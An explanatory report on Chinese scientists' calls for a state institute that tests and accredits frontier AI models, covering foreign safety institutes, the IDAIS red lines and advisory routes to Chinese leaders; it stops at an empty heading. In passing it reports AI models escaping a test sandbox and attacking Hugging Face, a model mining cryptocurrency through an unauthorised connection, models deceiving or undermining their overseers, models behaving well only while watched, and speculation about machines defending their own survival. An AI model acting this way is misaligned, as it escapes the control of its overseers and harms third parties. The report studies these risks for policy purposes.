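# Chinese AI safety advocacy and the proposal for a state institute to accredit frontier models

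## AI safety institutes, Chinese regulators and the terms of the debate

Some Chinese scientists and policy scholars want their government to test the most capable AI models and approve those that pass before companies release them. People disagree about whether the state should do this, and the answer depends a good deal on what "approve" means.

The best-known public call for a Chinese AI safety institute came at a conference in July 2024. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, recounts how Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, urged China to set one up. They wanted this partly so that China could join a growing network of such institutes abroad. The foreign institutes tested models and gave advice but did not approve anything. A call for a Chinese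 institute could therefore mean a research laboratory or a body that approves models, and the two would have very different effects on a Chinese AI company.

### The models and the fear

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any model has reached. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, defines it slightly more strictly, as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. Both definitions are relative, so a model can stop qualifying when others overtake it, even if it hasn't changed.

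The words "at or near" in the definition of frontier models matter for China. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best American-style closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A Chinese testing scheme might have few Chinese models to test if it covered only those at the frontier, but including models near the frontier would bring in the country's main developers.

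GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are also open-weight models, meaning that their developers have published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, sells access, and can withdraw the model later. Once weights are published, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which includes training away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing after release is therefore too late to keep the model out of anyone's hands, and testing before release covers only the version that the developer submitted.

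Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The British Cabinet Office describes it more briefly, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), as autonomous systems evading human oversight. It differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a working model to cause harm, such as a cyberattack. Tests for misuse measure how much a model would help a malicious user. Loss of control is harder to test for, because testers have to set up a situation in which the model has room to act and no one has asked it for harm, then see what it does.

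### What the foreign institutes can and cannot do

An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Britain and the United States created the first two in late 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed, and no two institutes have quite the same job. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator that does almost no research, as Elmgren and Guest point out, yet it has represented the EU at the institutes' meetings.

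The British and American institutes and the international network of institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, to stress weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. Governments agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

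China's participation was limited. It sent delegations to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but did not sign the Seoul statement about a network of AI safety institutes and was not invited to the San Francisco meeting. In February 2025 it launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions.

The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an arrangement that depends on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 it proved to depend on the US government's goodwill too, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. In October the Cabinet Office announced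 that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and that the government would look at stronger legal protections. The measures it named concern essential services and incident reporting, and would not give the institute a say over releases.

CAISI also works by agreement. CIO Dive reported that it signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations in May 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. The story contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned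 to put three of the centre's senior officials under White House supervision.

Yet the US government did hold back frontier models in 2026, in ways that bear on the Chinese debate. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models were covered. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, then its newest public model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,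 so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration agreed.

The Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both call this licensing in all but name, the latter in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Their agreement despite their political differences makes the description more credible. The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

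The testing centre, however, "has no authority to restrict models", as the Atlantic Council observed in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order against Fable 5 came from the bureau that runs export controls, under unpublished criteria. The EU's AI Office comes closer to combining testing and enforcement, since it can evaluate models, demand changes and fine developers, but it does not certify models before release. A Chinese institute that both tested and approved models would have no close precedent among these bodies.

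### Ban, licence, filing, certification, accreditation

People often run together five instruments that place quite different burdens on a developer.

A ban forbids something regardless of what tests show, as many countries forbid asbestos in new buildings. Under a licensing system, an activity is forbidden until an authority approves a particular applicant. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator has reviewed the trial results. People in Washington meant this kind of system in 2026 when they talked of an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order firmly rejected the idea.

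A filing requires less than a licence, at least on paper. The applicant gives the authority certain information and may then go ahead. For example, someone who opens a café in Britain has to register it with the local council, and the council cannot refuse. The Chinese term is *bei'an* (备案), but in Chinese internet regulation a filing is closer to a licence than the word suggests. Elmgren and Guest describe the state's registry of algorithms as a "quasi-licensing regime", and the filing that public generative AI services must complete before launch may also work like a licence.

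To certify a product, a body independent of its maker checks it against a written standard and attests that it conforms. The safety mark on a kettle is a familiar example. Whether shops may sell a product without such a mark is a separate legal question. In China, they may not sell a long list of goods, from cables to cars, without the compulsory certification mark, which therefore works much like a licence.

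Accreditation confirms that a laboratory or certification firm is competent. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service assesses these organisations, not the products they check. Specialists also confuse the terms, as when Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the service could "certify" firms that evaluate AI models, which strictly would be accrediting them.

In the sections that follow, accreditation of a model means official confirmation, after testing, that it meets a stated safety standard. A standards lawyer would call this certification. References to the approval of a testing laboratory mention the laboratory explicitly. The definition does not specify whether a developer may release a model that fails or was never submitted. If the developer may, accreditation is a mark of quality; otherwise it is a licence, and most of the objections to licensing apply.

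### Who is who among the Chinese authorities

China has no single AI regulator. Companies deal first with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content and has become the main regulator of public AI services. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and runs the algorithm registry.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry. It contains a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which evaluates AI models. CAICT also leads an industry alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over companies, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers public research, and one of its vice ministers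 led the delegation to Bletchley.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) drafts the five-year plans and guides large investments, so its main interest in AI is growth. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, approaches AI through its concern with espionage and leaked data. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the national standards body, handles the technical detail. It wrote a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework and standards for testing the output of generative models.

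The remits of China's AI regulators overlap. Seven agencies jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. A new institute would have to establish its role alongside these agencies, and Elmgren and Guest saw signs of competition for that role as early as 2024.

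The Party centre sits above the ministries. It consists of the Politburo, its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, and the central commissions through which Party leaders direct the state. CAC is also the office of the cyberspace commission, and since 2023 the science ministry has served the commission for science and technology. The centre tends to set a direction and leave the agencies to work out which of them will carry it out. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for "oversight systems" for AI safety, in a part of its decision that dealt with large threats to the public such as natural disasters, but it did not settle which agency should build them.

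### One word for safety and security

The Chinese text of that decision uses the term AI *anquan* (安全). The word covers both safety, roughly protection from accidents and failures, and security, protection from enemies and attackers. It is used for both food safety and national security, and Chinese speakers rarely need to choose between the two meanings. When Britain changed its institute's name from Safety to Security, English-speaking observers read a change of policy into it, but *anquan* would translate both words.

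Context usually shows whether the Chinese term means "safety" or "security", but with AI it often doesn't, because Chinese authorities test for both at once. IAPS uses "safety/security" to describe TC260's standard for generative AI, whose tests cover bias, breaches of privacy and political control over content. An early draft of the standard also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard that followed left them out. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, also combines the two, covering gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality" and apparently whether a model makes "appeals for rights", which is somewhat relevant to fears of an AI takeover.

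The broad meaning of *anquan* can help the scientists who worry about loss of control. They can present their concern to officials as a matter of *anquan*, which the Party already ranks very high, without asking anyone to accept a foreign idea. But an official can also agree with them completely while thinking of censorship. A certificate of *anquan* might attest that a model will not help anyone make a pathogen, that its operators can still shut it down, or that it will not criticise the Party, and only the list of tests behind the certificate would show which.

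## Why some Chinese scientists warn about advanced AI

The Chinese scientists who first warned about advanced AI worried more about the possibility of machines one day acting against the people who built them than about forbidden content. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group in the late 2010s, several years before ChatGPT.

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among the first Chinese scientists to warn about advanced AI. In May 2019 he helped draft the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, published with leading universities and companies. Much of the document covers privacy, fairness and other common topics in ethics codes. The Beijing AI Principles also encourage continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence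 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them. They call for countries and companies to cooperate to avoid a destructive race. The principles were not binding, but they probably made superintelligence a more respectable subject in Chinese institutions.

Computer scientists as well as ethicists have warned about advanced AI. Fang Bingxing, whom many call the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, wrote in 2020 about machines that evolve a need to defend their own "right to survive". He thought such machines might harm people to protect themselves, with disastrous results for humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes him alongside computer scientists at Peking University, who argued that an intelligence explosion,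 in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would be catastrophic by default. Fang's case suggests that the Chinese experts who want to control speech and those who want to control machines can overlap.

In May 2023, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, the former Baidu president, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no argument or policy proposal, but within a few months Zeng and Zhang had joined a group that offered both.

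### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to agree on a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, lists 19 signatories, four of whom held posts in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang.

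The Oxford signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, and saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. They wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines, and operators to shut down any system that crossed one immediately, along with every copy. They called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

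In the English text of the Oxford statement, developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, both during training and before deployment. In the Chinese text, however, they should prove this to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which amounts to a licence. Four prominent Chinese scientists had thus endorsed prior approval of frontier models, without specifying who would give it, nine months before Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly urged China to set up an institute.

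The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, drew a larger Chinese contingent. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 13 of the 24 signatories worked in China. They included BAAI's chairman Huang Tiejun, the governance scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

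Their main product was a list of five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
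- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The red line on deception protects the others, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers could pass tests for the other lines too. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". To enforce the lines across borders, they proposed giving a country access to global markets for its AI only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard.

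In Venice in September 2024, the group described what such a proof might look like. The signatories thought that testing could alert people to risks but gave too coarse an understanding of a model to guarantee that an advanced system was safe. They therefore wanted developers of models above an early-warning threshold to submit a safety case, a practice borrowed from other safety-critical engineering fields. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it, and monitoring would continue after release. Less capable models would need only limited testing.

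This is the closest thing to accreditation of a frontier model that the dialogues have produced. However, the experts would approve the developer's argument, and test results would be only part of the evidence. The signatories also wanted states to fund their AI safety institutes properly, though China did not have one at the time.

The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 was mainly about deception. The signatories held that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to the organisers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring before and after deployment, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the MIIT think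 tank that runs safety assessments of Chinese models. So by 2025 at least some of the people who would probably be involved in any Chinese testing scheme had publicly endorsed the concern about loss of control.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, turned to misuse. The signatories expected that within a year, people or groups with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. They thought biological misuse would soon follow, and placed loss of control among the later risks. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is the most specific of the five about testing. The signatories said governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before deployment and, if necessary, a delayed release, and should write this into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary commitments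 alone. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can reverse their release. They also said the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, should build their own capacity to evaluate models, so that developers alone don't make the important judgements.

Misuse is easier to test for than loss of control, so emphasizing misuse makes a testing institute easier to argue for. But an institute built to test for misuse might do little about loss of control, the danger that first brought the scientists together.

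Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed in London, so they have signed all five statements. Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed the first three. Huang Tiejun signed only in Beijing. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory helped to host, but he is not on the list of signatories.

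### Two wider appeals in 2025

Chinese scientists also joined an appeal with a much broader range of signatories. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported. The campaign's own page, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, lists Huang Tiejun and Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), among the initial signatories. Tsinghua academics Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan also signed, as did Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI.

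In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Chinese state media discussed the idea. A commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi about superintelligence and why safety should come first. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

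People who propose accrediting models assume that some can pass, but supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence think no superintelligent system could pass at present, because nobody knows how to control one. The two policies can coexist if accreditation covers today's frontier models and the prohibition covers what might come after them, but somebody would then have to decide which systems to prohibit.

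### Different dangers and different remedies

The Chinese advocates disagree about where the danger comes from, and so about what an institute could do about it, though the joint statements make them look more united.

Yao's argument draws on his own field, the theory of computation. Theorists can often prove that an algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, whose behaviour emerges from training rather than from an explicit design. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Jin (2025) reports Yao's view that AI's lack of theoretical guarantees makes safety all the more critical as AGI brings many commercial applications. Yao thought that AGI was arriving sooner than expected, and pointed to experts who doubt that people could control something smarter than themselves. But he also said that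 people everywhere can live better lives if governance works well, and that he would like Shanghai to become a world centre for AI governance. If the problem is that nobody can prove how these systems will behave, accreditation based on tests would address only part of it.

Ya-Qin Zhang, who has spent much of his career at Microsoft and then Baidu, worries about the power of the technology itself. In 2023 he compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether humankind would have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. He concludes that governments and companies should invest heavily in safety research and engineering for frontier models, not that AI should never be built. On this view, an institute would be useful mainly as a place to do this work.

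Zeng Yi sees the problem as partly moral. He has argued that a future superintelligence may see us as we see ants, and he asks why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that we had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. He thinks the biggest obstacle to living alongside AI lies in human beings. His worry doesn't depend on the assumption, which is far from obvious, that a superintelligence would take its morals from our example. A being much more capable than us would need some reason to look after us, and no one has shown how to give it one. No laboratory test of a model could solve that problem, which may be why Zeng puts so much emphasis on going slowly.

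Huang Tiejun endorsed limits on what models may be able to do, first in Beijing in 2024 and again by signing the 2025 call. Red lines have the advantage that the state only has to recognise a short list of things no AI may do, and doesn't need a theory of what safe AI looks like. But several of the Beijing red lines concern what a model is *able* to do, which is hard to verify because a tester who fails to make a model copy itself hasn't shown that it can't.

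Zhou Bowen wants safety to catch up with capability, and is less concerned with stopping development. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he proposed the "AI 45-degree law". He argues that developers should move along the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, so that neither gets far ahead, but that capability is now well in front. The idea suits a government that wants both development and security, since it involves more safety work rather than less AI. It is not much help yet as a rule for approving models, because nobody has agreed on units for either axis, so a tester could not say whether a particular model is on the line or far below it.

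### Zhang Hongjiang and the escape at OpenAI

Zhang Hongjiang has come closer than the others to asking for accreditation. He founded BAAI in 2018 after senior jobs at Microsoft and the software company Kingsoft, and is now also an investment partner at Source Code Capital, a Chinese venture capital firm. In a discussion published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that any AI model released in the future should pass safety certification. He didn't exempt open-source models, but thought they were easier to verify and review.

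An accident in July 2026 gave him a new argument. OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased successor by having them look for software vulnerabilities in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from the outside world. According to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), the models escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Chinese developers had already seen a less serious incident in March, when developers affiliated with Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency unprompted, after it had connected to an outside server without permission.

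Zhang discussed the OpenAI incident with the business news service Yicai during a forum in Singapore, and Yicai Global published the interview on 29 September as *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. He called the escape a very important event because nobody had designed the model to do harm, not because of the damage. He said it had worked out its own course of action "without realizing the risks involved". When a criminal uses AI in an attack, the police can look for a person whose motives they understand. In this case, the harmful plan came from an ordinary commercial product during a routine test.

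Zhang thought the incident might mean that AI had crossed some red lines. It is doubtful whether it crossed the red line on cyberattacks that he signed in Beijing, because that line concerns attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and Zhang did not base his argument on the harm. But the line also concerns what a model can do on its own, and after July it was much harder to argue that models lacked the ability.

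Zhang's explanation of the escape is open to question. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests the security risks of new models, told reporters in a story carried by ChinaTechNews that the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". A model with a better grasp of consequences might have held back if Zhang is right, but might only have escaped more competently if Ladish is. An institute would need to know which explanation is correct because tests can catch a model that fails to see a risk by presenting it with that risk, while a model that sees the risk and doesn't care may behave well for as long as it believes someone is watching.

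Zhang also pointed to the pace of progress, noting that general-purpose models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad without specialised training. He found the idea of an AI with an IQ above 140 and vast knowledge frightening. The comparison with human IQ is loose, and the medals were already a year old, but his conclusion doesn't depend on either. He wanted the industry to immediately start putting more energy and money into testing whether models are reliable and secure, and less into making them more capable.

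Zhang did not trust developers to do this unprompted. Companies and countries are competing to launch more advanced models, and a company that stops to check its model more thoroughly pays for the checks alone and loses customers to its rivals. He therefore wanted supervision across borders that puts security first. The same reasoning counts against leaving supervision to one government, because a country that restrains its own developers is in much the same position as a company that restrains itself. He accepted that if one nation paused, another might catch up. But he rejected the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and said that national interests "must yield" when humanity's survival is at risk. Governments are least likely to accept this part of his case.

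Several of the Chinese advocates compare AI with nuclear technology, but Zhang used the comparison mainly to show why AI is harder to regulate. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that other countries can check with satellite images and seismic instruments, while an AI model is software and much harder to track. Also, a limited number of national institutions control most nuclear testing, whereas companies all over the world develop AI models and put commercial success first.

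Zhang did think AI developers could learn from how the nuclear industry funds research. He said most research funding for nuclear plants now goes into safety, to prevent another Chernobyl. In the earlier discussion he put the share at 95 per cent of research and development spending on plant equipment, a figure that surprised him when he heard it at a closed-door meeting. The figure is hearsay and may well be too high, but even a much lower one would make AI companies look careless by comparison. Zhang has twice signed a call for them to spend a third on safety.

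Zhang's contrast with nuclear weapons is a little overdrawn. A finished model fits on a set of disks, but training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are not easy to hide. Zhang and his fellow signatories relied on this in 2023 when they asked governments to monitor such data centres. The contrast holds much better after training, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can count the copies.

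### How widely Chinese experts share the concern

Warnings have also come from the companies that build the technology. In an opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) mentions Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, while discussing the latest warnings. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what either man fears, and even weaker evidence of whether he would accept a testing body with power over his own products.

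Signatures on the joint statements are firmer evidence. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, and its founder Tang Jie signed both the Venice statement and the 2025 call. A co-founder of the developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Yet Zhipu makes GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models closest to the frontier. The Oxford signatories would have required a model that crossed a red line to be shut down, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Tang may believe that his models are still safe enough to release. It's also possible that he wants rules for everyone because he can't hold back alone, which was Zhang Hongjiang's point about self-restraint.

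Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who is not one of the regular signatories, discussed the dangers of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in an interview that appeared in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Xue Lan talked about AI risks and China's responsibility for governing them in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which the newsletter Pekingnology introduced to foreign readers. Party leaders have voiced some of the same worries. Senior people can evidently raise the subject in official newspapers without embarrassment, though these examples don't show how many of China's AI researchers agree.

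The public reaction to the OpenAI escape was more mixed. ChinaTalk found that some Chinese commentators saw it as another example of dangerous American AI, and noted with satisfaction that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to repair its security. Others asked what Chinese organisations should do about the same threat. An escape can therefore strengthen the case for testing Chinese models or persuade people that the problem is American.

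Collections of quotations can easily exaggerate how common the concern is. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and picked out statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, so their method was unlikely to find sceptics. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential threat as an influential minority. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has a similar slant. It is a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and it presents Yao, Zeng and Xue as leaders of CnAISDA who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. Their statements are good evidence of what these three important people think, but not of how many of their colleagues agree.

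A survey can partly correct for this kind of selection. In April 2024 Nick Corvino and a colleague, both affiliated with Peking University, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. About four in five expected AI to do more good than harm. They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. The respondents were elite students, not working researchers, and they answered more than two years before the escape at OpenAI, so their answers are a historical baseline. The figures suggest that in 2024 Yao and his fellow signatories were much more worried about extinction from AI than students on their own campuses. The students also overwhelmingly favoured government regulation of AI, so a Chinese testing institute might find support among people who are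 not very worried about extinction.

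## How safety-minded researchers reach Chinese policymakers

Scientists who fear losing control of AI don't need most of their colleagues to agree with them if they can persuade policymakers. Chinese academics often bring ideas to the government and advise senior Party leaders, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. But university presidents are generally Party officials, who keep research in line with national goals. Party leaders may therefore give scholars access because they already like what those scholars have to say.

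### The channels

Xue Lan has the clearest advisory role. He runs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, where he is also dean of an international master's programme, and he is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired an expert committee under the science ministry that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, and Zeng Yi sits on the same committee. The norms included a call for AI to always stay under human control. Xue later signed the Beijing red lines. Xi Jinping's first known mention of AI and loss of control came five years after the norms. The norms had little visible effect on regulation at first. The binding rules of the next two years dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content.

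Andrew Yao's influence depends more on prestige. Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao leads an institute at Tsinghua whose elite undergraduate class feeds some of the country's leading AI start-ups, and he also heads the university's new College of AI. Singer and colleagues list no government committee post for him comparable to Xue's. He advises the government mainly through CnAISDA, the network he helped build, which also represents China abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where Premier Li Qiang also spoke, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "we are going to be eliminated" if we do nothing. Someone with less standing might have found it harder to say this there.

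Committees that write technical standards offer a less visible route. In January 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft list of standards to develop, some of which would address loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Topics on the draft list may not reach a final standard, since TC260 dropped long-term risks from its earlier work on generative AI.

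State think tanks write the reports that officials use. In September 2024, CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on the safety of large models that discussed loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. It returned to frontier risks in three more reports that December. Concordia AI thinks CAICT may publish more on AI governance than any comparable Chinese institution.

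CAICT has also briefed the Politburo. At the Politburo's regular study sessions, an expert explains a subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech that signals his wishes to the bureaucracy. On 30 January 2026 the subject was "future industries", and the expert was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT. He also made policy recommendations, according to the official summary translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Two of his CAICT colleagues had signed the Shanghai statement on AI deception six months earlier. Yu had a good opportunity to raise loss of control, but the summary doesn't describe what he told the Politburo, and his subject also included technologies such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

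For its session on AI in April 2025, the Politburo chose a different sort of expert, Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, described him as an old-school researcher from outside the areas that are now booming, and saw his selection as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models or AGI. Opportunities to brief the leaders on technology are at least becoming more common. About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with it, up from about 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026).

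Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature, can put proposals on the public record. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects several from that year's meeting. Qi Xiangdong, chair of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier as it gained "superhuman" abilities and wider permissions. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Both men recommended using more AI in cyber defence, which would benefit their businesses.

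Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the CPPCC's standing committee, made a broader case in *People's Daily* for stronger laws, supervised trials of new AI products, and an AI emergency system that would involve many departments and hold regular drills. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) dates the article to 11 March 2026. Xi had called for an emergency response system for AI eleven months earlier. Miao was therefore probably working out the details of a system the leadership had already requested, so his article reveals little about where the idea came from.

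Former officials can speak to foreigners with more authority than most professors, and the government can still disown them. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She introduced CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the government had supported its creation. In the same article, she defended Chinese open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Fu shares some of the scientists' fears, but here she was also defending an important Chinese industry.

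Fu's centre takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, which diplomats call "track 2". Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, began one such series on AI before he died in 2023. Another, between Fu's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington, produced parallel glossaries so that experts in both countries would use terms the same way. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and another organisation, INHR, brought Chinese and Western experts together to discuss AI and biological risks, the first such talks according to Concordia AI. Concordia AI also acts as a go-between. In October 2026 its delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Such visits show Chinese experts reaching Americans, but it is harder to document what the participants tell officials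 when they get home.

### What the leadership has said since 2024

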